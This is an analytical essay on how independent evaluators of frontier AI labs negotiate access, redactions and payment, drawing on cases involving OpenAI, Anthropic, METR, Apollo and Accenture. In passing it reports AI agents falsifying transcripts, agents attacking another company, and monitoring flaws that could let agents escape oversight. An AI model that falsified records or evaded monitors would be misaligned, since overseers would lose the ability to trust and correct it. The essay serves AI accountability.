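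This sentence gives the public a useful safeguard, because the client cannot hide an important piece of evidence without the public learning that something is missing. But it covers only information that was important to the researchers' conclusions. If they had found a serious danger unrelated to their seven questions, OpenAI could have removed any mention of it and the statement would still have been true. An evaluator could close this gap by promising to disclose the removal of anything "important to our conclusions or to public safety".

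OpenAI also commented on matters other than secrets, and the researchers made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of this was surely helpful, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems better. But emphasis and tone affect how worried a reader becomes. For example, the researchers reported that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and added that all the falsification they saw was small in scale. The same facts in the opposite order would sound more alarming. OpenAI may not have influenced that sentence, but readers can't tell which sentences its comments changed.

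### The footnote about future invitations

Wijk and colleagues write in their fifth footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from sharing information about misbehaving models. They were aware that their report might put developers off inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and this awareness affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. They add that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

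The footnote mixes METR's interest in keeping its access with the public's interest in future investigations. The public's interest is a respectable reason for care, because if a harsh report on one incident led every developer to refuse outside investigators, the public would learn less about the next ten. OpenAI had no legal duty to let METR in, and when the researchers asked for better data, it had tripled the number of days.

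But almost any critical report might deter some company, so an evaluator could use this second motive to justify softening any of them. The worst findings are the most likely to frighten other developers, so an evaluator who follows this reasoning consistently will write most cautiously about the dangers that most need plain words. And since both motives lead to the same gentle wording, an evaluator may sincerely believe that it is protecting the public when it is protecting its own access.

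The researchers' assurance about their substantive claims is of limited help, because a report can contain nothing false and still leave readers less worried than its authors are. Without the footnote, however, readers would not have known about the pressure. Other evaluators who depend on access presumably feel it too.

Besides disclosing this pressure, an evaluator can guard against it by settling the wording and severity rating of each main conclusion before the client sees a draft. After that, the evaluator should change them only for a factual reason, and should record that reason. Someone who has no dealings with the client can then compare the tone of the original and final versions. The evaluator can still encourage future invitations without softening any findings, by giving the company time to respond, publishing its reply and thanking it for its cooperation.

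### A 61-page report and a short summary

Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The work overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation, but the rules on publication were stricter. Each organisation sent one researcher. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but escorted them on site and required them to use its devices, which never left the building.

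The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says the public received a broad summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions this time, but they said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

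OpenAI had good reason to keep most of the 61 pages private. A detailed account of how to evade monitoring could help an attacker, or an AI agent that came across it. But OpenAI did not need to stop the evaluators from revealing that it had made redactions. A sentence such as "OpenAI removed one finding that we consider important" contains no instructions for an attack. The Hugging Face researchers had the right to publish that kind of sentence that same summer, so OpenAI can't have thought it too dangerous in principle.

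OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the repairs. It is also unclear from OpenAI's statement whether some of the vulnerabilities affected anything else. The evaluators had examined the system as it was on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. With a few more days in October, they could have determined whether the repairs worked, and the public summary could have included the answer without explaining any of the flaws.

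### The October negotiations over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that month asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

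The companies took a harder line in private, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. As recently as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks said, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators working inside them could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to a competitor. The parties also discussed having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

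Anthropic replied that this description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

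OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with the summary METR and Redwood published later that month, where they reported that they could not independently disclose redactions. OpenAI may have been describing its newer terms. It had clearly moved away from the written approval in its 2025 excerpts, but an evaluator should rely on the redaction terms in its own contract.

Anthropic's rule for new firms is understandable, because an unfamiliar evaluator is more likely to misread a model or mishandle a secret. But a new firm also has more to gain from pleasing its first large client, so if the client can reject its report, the firm has a strong reason to write one the client will like. Anthropic could ask an experienced evaluator to check a new firm's report for errors instead of giving itself the power to approve it.

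A company can also sincerely claim secrecy over facts that the public needs. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies treat as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk. For instance, details of how a company trains its model may be valuable to competitors and may also explain why the model deceives people. Someone both sides trust could decide such cases, but a company that decides alone will usually favour secrecy.

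### Apollo's agreement with OpenAI

Apollo Research wanted to work inside AI companies because it thought testing finished models had become inadequate. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. The risks also depend on the company's procedures, which an outsider can't observe by talking to a chatbot. Apollo therefore called for access equivalent to an employee's. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access".

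On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo, METR and two other research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the announcement. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff would work at OpenAI for four months. They would examine four areas:

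- whether training rewards models for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control
- whether tests can provoke subversion
- whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models
- whether anyone monitoring the models' reasoning would notice.

OpenAI agreed to provide relevant code, data, training results and partly trained models, but only for specified claims, models and periods. It could withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information made it look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo planned two public reports. OpenAI could ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding was unfavourable. Apollo could explain how the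 redactions affected its conclusions.

Under a separate rule, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI does, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for proof in the system's records. But if OpenAI withholds those records on security grounds, Apollo can tell readers only that the company declined an attestation and that Apollo therefore can't reach a conclusion about monitoring. Readers wouldn't learn that monitoring had stopped.

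OpenAI's rule has some merit. An engineer talking in a corridor may be wrong or repeating gossip, and it is easier to hold the company to a formal statement. But requiring evaluators to have a second source would prevent most of those errors. That source could be another employee, whereas OpenAI's rule requires either the company's agreement or independent proof.

If OpenAI employees who are not on an approved list approach Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An unlisted employee who wants to report a problem confidentially would therefore be identified to OpenAI first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack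 messages. OpenAI answered that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

The right to publish changed from one agreement to the next:

| Agreement | OpenAI's power over the text | What evaluators could tell readers about missing material |
|---|---|---|
| Contract excerpts of 2025 | Written approval before publication | Nothing confidential without permission, including the contract's terms |
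| Hugging Face investigation | Could redact any non-public information | Whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions |
| Test of the monitoring system | Could redact sensitive information | They could not independently disclose the redactions |
| Apollo's pilot | Could request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding was unfavourable | How redactions and refused attestations affected their conclusions |

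### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Before it announced the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Mowshowitz, who reports this, leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

Mikita Balesni, one of the three, describes that week differently. Balesni saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised access like an employee's, and nobody had a good answer. All three former employees think the November terms are a retreat from Altman's promise and make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

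These accounts can both be true, since someone can break a rule about sharing information and still be right that evaluators receive too little of it. Whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for helping evaluators depends on what the former employees shared, with whom, and with what permission. They have a personal reason to criticise OpenAI, which has legal and commercial reasons to defend its decision.

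Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they probably make other staff more cautious. An engineer who isn't sure whether an evaluator is allowed to see a document now has good reason to withhold it. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling staff in writing what they may share and promising not to punish honest mistakes. Evaluators should ask for this promise before they start, because they depend on employees to tell them which questions to ask.

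### The dispute over "one part of one model's training"

The disagreement between Apollo and OpenAI became public in early December 2026. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted "the full scope of our assessment to be one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to provide. Chen was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during talks. He said that evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could request more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify what was inaccurate in Meinke's statement,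 and that neither side identified a request OpenAI had refused.

The two descriptions are more alike than they sound. The training run that Chen described used reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. Even a large run of this kind is only one part of one model's training. The real dispute seems to be whether OpenAI was offering this as a first instalment, as Chen's word "initial" suggests, or as the whole assessment, as Meinke's "full scope" suggests.

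If Meinke is right, the access is far too narrow for the questions Apollo agreed to answer. Records of one training run can help show whether that run rewarded subversion, but not whether other models have attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Chen's complaint about timing deserves some weight, because a public accusation can make a negotiation harder. Meinke's would also have been more useful if it had specified what Apollo requested, when, and what OpenAI answered, so that readers could judge the refusal for themselves. But Meinke was describing the conditions of the work, not revealing a confidential finding. OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain those conditions, and had already benefited from announcing the arrangement. If Apollo had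 waited for its final report, the public might have believed for months that a much broader assessment was under way.

Apollo had also acknowledged before the dispute that the pilot's terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It accepted them anyway as a first step.

### Do restricted evaluations give companies credibility they haven't earned?

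Critics think evaluators shouldn't lend their names to arrangements like these. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what the evaluators examine. OpenAI often approves the members of the evaluators' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. It also offers each group different terms. METR's first assessment under the November agreement covers a single training run, although METR had proposed a much broader survey of how models misbehave.

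The timing makes this objection more serious. A company can announce that four respected organisations are examining its models on the day it signs the agreements, while the limits appear in footnotes and the results arrive months later. Even if Apollo reports that it could not reach a conclusion, many people will remember only that OpenAI let it in. Politicians may also feel less need to require outside evaluations by law if companies appear to arrange them voluntarily.

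The team's size can be misleading too. Anthropic was due to give six outsiders employee-level access when Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He still preferred the arrangement to no access.

Defenders of restricted evaluations can point to results. Without the Hugging Face investigation, the public would have had to rely largely on OpenAI to explain why hundreds of its agents attacked another company. The test of the monitoring system revealed weaknesses that OpenAI says it has fixed. Access can also grow, as it did in August when it went from two days to six, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz thinks the November terms clearly fall short of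 Altman's promise, but he is glad the work is happening because nobody forced OpenAI to accept it.

Both sides can be right about the same evaluation, because it may reveal something new and still make the company look more trustworthy than it should. Which effect is stronger depends largely on the result. If evaluators with limited access find a fault, the fault is real, though they may have missed others, but if they find nothing, the limited access could be the reason.

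Suppose a company has carried out ten training runs, and models learned to evade monitoring in two of them. An evaluator who can examine one run, chosen at random, has an 80% chance of finding no problem. If the evaluator can examine five randomly chosen runs, the chance falls to about 22%. If the company chooses the run, the evaluator can't calculate the odds. OpenAI's choice of its largest run is defensible, since a problem there could matter more than one in a small experiment, but finding no problem there would be little evidence that the other runs were free of problems.

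The critics' objection therefore has little force against the Hugging Face report, in which the researchers described serious misbehaviour and explained most of the limits on their work. It has more force against the summary of the monitoring test, because readers could not learn what OpenAI had removed. But that summary was not flattering, so it gave OpenAI little undeserved credit. The objection would be strongest if Apollo gave a favourable verdict on all four of its questions after seeing only one training run. Apollo should accept restricted access if it can answer a narrower question honestly, but it should refuse to let OpenAI present the answer as a verdict on OpenAI's models in general.

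### The least an evaluator should disclose

Transluce published its terms before starting work, and they are a good model. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will report what further access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It also discloses that OpenAI must approve its embedded staff and that Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. The unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will at least see them.

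Every evaluator with privileged access should publish at least the following:

1. The questions, systems and dates it examined, who chose them, and which important matters they excluded.
2. How many people worked on the evaluation, for how long, and which version of the system they tested.
3. What it asked to see, what the client refused or delivered late, and the client's reason.
4. Who approved the evaluators and chose the employees they could interview, and whether someone from the client was present.
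5. What money, credits or other business it receives from the client.
6. Whether the client could review, redact or approve the report, and whether its comments changed any conclusion or its emphasis.
7. Whether the client removed anything important to the conclusions or to public safety, even if the evaluator can't describe it.
8. Which of the client's claims it did not check, especially claims to have repaired a fault.
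9. Which questions it could not answer as a result.

If a client objects that a list of refused requests could expose secret projects, the evaluator can usually describe the requests in general terms. For example, this statement would reveal almost nothing to a competitor: "We asked for records of how staff use one unreleased model. OpenAI declined, citing security, so we have no opinion on whether that model misbehaves in internal use."

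The first five items should appear when the company announces the evaluation, or on the evaluator's website that day, because the public starts giving the company credit immediately. The evaluator should update these items if the terms change. The remaining items belong on the first page of the report and in any summary the company prints.

An evaluator can't make these disclosures under a contract that treats its own terms as confidential, so before it sees anything secret, it has to negotiate the right to describe its limits. Evaluators can reasonably compromise on how much evidence they publish, since some evidence is dangerous or commercially valuable. They should turn down the work if the client won't let them say that evidence is missing.

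## Accenture at Anthropic and the problem of who pays

An evaluator with the right to publish a harsh report may still write a gentle one because it wants the client's next contract. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture, a consulting company, to evaluate its models from the inside. Accenture was already earning money helping other businesses use those models. When it announced the agreement, Anthropic said that funding for evaluators should eventually come from somewhere else.

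### The agreement between Anthropic and Accenture

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the team will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as people intend. Anthropic said embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

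Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic described the money as building capacity in independent evaluation, while Accenture described it more broadly as investment in AI safety. Readers can't tell from these figures how much Anthropic will pay Faculty for the evaluation.

The two companies were already close business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it and Accenture were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large organisations adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. The companies have since launched a joint cybersecurity product, Cyber.AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. On its website, Accenture offers clients a "ready-made bench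 of Claude experts" and full-scale deployment "with less risk". If Faculty reported that Claude was dangerous, Accenture would find these services harder to sell.

Faculty was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, but METR seems to have received employee-level access first. On 15 October Anthropic said that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's other partnerships, including the one with Faculty, were at an early stage and gave more limited access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR planned to use its own money, so Anthropic is trying two payment models at once.

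### Why Anthropic chose to pay Accenture

Anthropic said it was paying Faculty directly because the work is urgent and there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. In the long term, it said, the money should come from pooled or government sources. It had already proposed this in June, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

Capacity is another reason. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), while Accenture has about 799,000 people. Most of them know nothing about testing advanced models, but a company of that size can recruit and train specialists faster than a small nonprofit. Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, said being part of Accenture allowed his company to work on a scale that could move the whole industry.

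Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. This knowledge is useful because a tester who has watched a bank connect Claude to its payment system will think of failures that a researcher who has only used Claude in a chat window would miss. But Accenture gains much of it by selling and installing the models it will now judge, so the same work that gives it expertise also gives it a conflict of interest.

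Warner told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, and called independence critical. Nothing suggests that this is insincere. But urgency explains only why Anthropic would pay an evaluator itself, not why the evaluator had to be a company with so much other business to lose.

### The researchers' conditions for independence

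The AI researchers' public letter on outside evaluation appeared on the day of the announcement, initially with more than 100 signatures. The signatories asked for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" and set three minimum conditions, which AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes. Under these conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, and the evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business with them" or accept any payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

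Accenture meets the condition on ownership, as a separate company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. It appears to fail the condition on other business. Anthropic probably accounts for little of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion a year, but a dedicated business group, a joint product and 30,000 trained staff would be "significant" by any ordinary standard.

The letter does not forbid an evaluator from taking a fee from the company it evaluates. A contract that pays Faculty the same amount for a good report and a bad one would satisfy the third condition as written. Anthropic has not suggested that Faculty's pay depends on its findings. But a client can make even a fixed fee depend on the findings in practice by renewing the contract only when it likes the results.

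The prospect of a sale can also influence an evaluator. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of the four organisations it brought in during November, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned it down, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An evaluator whose founders hope for an offer like that has a strong reason to stay on friendly terms with the potential buyer, even though it meets the ownership condition until it is sold. The researchers could extend their condition to cover takeover talks and ban buying an evaluator for some time after it reports.

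### How payment can bias a report without bribery

Clients can get favourable reports just by choosing their evaluators. Suppose ten competent evaluators would split evenly on whether a borderline model is safe enough to release. A client that knows their views can hire one of the five that would approve it. The evaluator then reports what it believes, and the public hears that an independent expert approved the model. Employers in New York can choose the auditors of their hiring software in much the same way.

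An evaluator that wants repeat work has another reason to be cautious. If a contract is worth $2 million a year, and the client has a 90% chance of renewing it after a mild report but a 60% chance after a harsh one, the harsh report costs the evaluator $600,000 in expected income. Knowing this can influence the evaluator's managers when they decide whether to call a result "serious" or "notable", even if nobody mentions it.

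A firm's other contracts can matter more to it than the evaluation. If the firm also has $50 million of consulting business that depends on the client's goodwill, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by five percentage points, the expected loss is $2.5 million, which is more than the fee for the evaluation. The people who write the report may never have met the consultants, but the firm's senior partners are responsible for both kinds of work.

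In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress later barred auditors of listed companies from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. American securities rules also forbid auditors from having direct business relationships with audit clients, beyond ordinary professional services and purchases. A joint business group like the one Accenture has with Anthropic would almost certainly disqualify a financial auditor.

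Staff may also hope to work for the client, since AI companies hire people with evaluators' skills. Every evaluator, paid or not, depends on the client for future access. Rumman Chowdhury, who now heads Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who has written an unfavourable report might ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" An evaluator can publish it anyway. But if many evaluators face the same pressure for years, some will soften their reports, and those that don't may get less work.

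### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much difference payment makes in practice comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measured the factory's emissions and sent a report to the state regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee.

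Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made several changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
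- They sent technical staff back to a random sample of plants, soon after the auditor's visit, to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the tiny particles in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors picked numbers that would satisfy the regulator.

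Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules had changed their incentives. This makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest or incompetent auditors.

By the end of the experiment, plants under the new system had also cut their pollution by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator tended to reserve its heaviest penalties for extreme violations.

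The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The fixed fee was also meant to cover the cost of taking real measurements, which the market price often did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from paying auditors enough to do the job. A pooled fund that pays AI evaluators without checking their work would copy only part of what succeeded in Gujarat.

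### What carries over to AI

Repeat measurement should carry over best. Suppose an evaluator runs 500 conversations with a model and reports dangerous answers in 10 of them. Someone else then picks 100 of those conversations at random, reruns them on the same version of the model and counts 15 dangerous answers, where the first report implied about two. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so either the evaluator was too lenient or the two testers used different criteria. The client would have to preserve the exact model version, and the evaluator would have to share its prompts with the second tester.

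Central payment would also be fairly easy to copy, since it needs only a fund and someone to run it. Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure smoke, but only a few organisations can test whether a model could help design a pathogen, and they differ in skill and method. Choosing among all evaluators at random might assign a biology test to a cybersecurity team. A fund could instead choose at random from three or four groups with the right expertise and let the developer object for a stated reason, such as a security risk.

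The experiment had some advantages that AI evaluation currently lacks. Factory smoke is subject to a legal limit, whereas evaluators have no agreed limit for deception or sycophancy. The second inspector to visit a chimney measured much the same thing as the first, but a language model may recognise a repeated test, or its developer may have changed the model by then. With 473 plants, the researchers could also see suspicious patterns in the readings that nobody could detect in reports on six AI developers.

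Most importantly, Gujarat's regulator could fine or close a plant. Honest reports reduced pollution because plants expected the regulator to act on them. An honest report on an AI model goes to the developer and perhaps the public, but in most places no authority has to respond, so better payment rules could make AI evaluations more truthful without making the models safer.

### Standards and limits on fees

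AEF-1, the voluntary standard behind SecureBio's disclosure of its shortened test, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. An evaluator that adopts it can tell a client that certain terms are not negotiable. This helps most when several evaluators adopt the standard, because a client that dislikes the terms then has fewer alternatives. But the client can still hire an evaluator that hasn't adopted the standard.

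Much of what a voluntary standard can achieve depends on disclosing conflicts of interest, which is easy and clearly better than secrecy but doesn't eliminate bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Valuing coins is very different from reporting on AI safety, but the result is a reason not to treat a conflict as solved once it has been disclosed.

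In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues discuss a benchmark under which no single client should provide more than about 10–15% of an auditor's revenue. Accountants use similar limits. Their international code requires extra checks when a firm earns more than 15% of its fees from one audit client of public importance for two years in a row. If this continues for five years, the firm normally has to give up the client.

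This benchmark suits AI evaluation badly. Accenture would pass it easily. Even if Anthropic spent its whole $1 billion on Accenture's services, the $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. But Faculty is much smaller than Accenture, and the managers responsible for the Anthropic account may depend on it heavily. For a large firm, the limit should apply to the unit that does the evaluation, and the firm should count all its business with the client.

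A small specialist might fail the benchmark however honest it is. Six companies signed September's voluntary commitment on outside evaluation. An evaluator that worked for all six and earned the same from each would get about 17% of its revenue from each client. One with only one or two clients would far exceed the benchmark's limit. Enforcing that limit now would push small specialists out and leave the work to large consultancies, the firms most likely to have other business with AI companies.

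Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. A strict limit on the share of revenue an evaluator can earn from one client could make that outcome more likely. A sensible compromise would be to let new evaluators exceed the limit for a few years if they publish the percentage and have no other business with the client.

### METR's refusal of payment

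METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. An evaluator that follows this policy has no fees or consulting contracts to lose when it criticises a developer. METR's critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 give some support for the policy.

METR still needs access, as its researchers acknowledged in their footnote to the Hugging Face report. A developer that can't cut an evaluator's pay can still decline to invite it back. For an organisation that exists to study unreleased models, this may hurt more than losing a fee.

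Evaluators that refuse fees still depend on donors. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, CNBC reported. An evaluator whose donors fear an AI catastrophe might look harder for signs of one than for discrimination or bad medical advice. Donors can also lose interest, and developers would then face less scrutiny even if their models were as dangerous as before.

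Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have also questioned METR's independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP. METR's statement about its funding addresses only part of this criticism. A donor who isn't an executive of an AI company may still own shares in one, and would then gain if a favourable report raised their value. Friendships and shared careers can also make evaluators more willing to believe a developer's explanation.

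The criticism would be stronger if it identified a finding that METR had softened for Anthropic. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, which counts against a simple story of favouritism but doesn't show what METR might have written about a company it knew less well. METR could address the objection by naming its large donors, stating which of them have a substantial interest in an AI company, and keeping staff with close personal ties to a developer off evaluations of that developer. People could then check the ties themselves instead of trusting METR or Sacks.

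Evaluators can also raise money from investors. Vals AI, which tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026. Investment lets an evaluator grow at first without charging AI developers. But investors will eventually want a return, so the evaluator still has to find paying customers. It will be most independent if those customers are the businesses that buy AI models, since they want to know about the models' faults.

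### Pooled funds and government money

With a pooled fund, evaluators are not paid directly by the developers they report on. In 2025 Tech Policy Press published a proposal for leading AI companies to pay into an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the first money. If six developers each paid $20 million a year, the fund would receive $120 million a year. A developer that disliked a report could not punish the evaluator by cancelling its contract, because the contract would be with the fund.

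The Frontier Model Forum should not run the pooled fund for long, because its members are the companies that need evaluating. They compete with one another, but all of them would benefit from lenient evaluators. A company must also be unable to stop paying after a bad report, so contributions could follow a formula based on revenue or computing power, with several years' payments committed in advance. An independent board could choose the evaluators, since letting each developer pick its own would leave in place the bias that comes from selection.

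Governments can pay for evaluations without needing to please a developer. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, uses public money to test models, including Claude Opus 4.6. But a government may want its AI industry to grow, or may use the same models in its own departments, and ministers can cut the evaluator's budget if they dislike its results. Unless the law requires developers to cooperate, a public evaluator also has to ask them for access, as private evaluators do.

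The models differ mainly in which form of dependence they leave behind:

| Source of money | Who usually chooses the evaluator | Remaining pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from the client | The client | Renewal, other contracts and access |
| Donations | The client, by granting access | Donors' interests and access |
| Pooled fund | The fund's board, if it is independent | Contributors' shared wish for leniency |
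| Government | A public body | Political priorities and, without a legal power, access |

A pooled fund with an independent board looks like the best of these for routine evaluations, because it provides steady money and lets someone other than the client choose the evaluator. Government evaluators are better placed to handle classified information about weapons. Donors remain useful for investigations that neither companies nor governments want to fund. The three can coexist, and one group may have a reason to report an error that another has a reason to overlook.

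### The White House accord and proposed laws

In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary commitment called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document, which President Trump also signed, commits the companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR. According to Reuters, the accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work. Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment at most.

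The accord does not define "independent", so very different arrangements can count. OpenAI said its November agreements with outside evaluators fulfilled its commitments under the accord, despite the limits on the evaluators' access. Anthropic could presumably make the same claim for Faculty. The researchers' conditions were short enough to include in the one-page accord without making it longer.

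The FRONTIER Act would go further. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026, and it was still a bill when CNBC described it in October. One of its main provisions concerns independent verification organisations, which Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, had proposed a year earlier. Under Fathom's plan, the government would license these organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has said the company supports the provision.

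A commentary in Fortune (2026) welcomed the bill for creating a market in independent verification, which could attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. A market would produce more evaluators, but if developers choose and pay them, they will compete partly on how easy they are to work with. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depended on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

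In Gujarat, the law already required the audits and auditors needed the state's approval, yet most violations of the particulate limit went unreported. A licence will discourage evaluators from filing false reports only if the licensing body repeats some of their tests and revokes the licences of those it catches. Lawmakers who want to copy what worked in Gujarat should also decide who assigns the evaluators and who pays them.

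California has moved faster than Congress. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. One sets up what CNBC calls a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had supported both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them the day Newsom signed them. Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards similar systems, and Massachusetts is considering independent evaluations more broadly.

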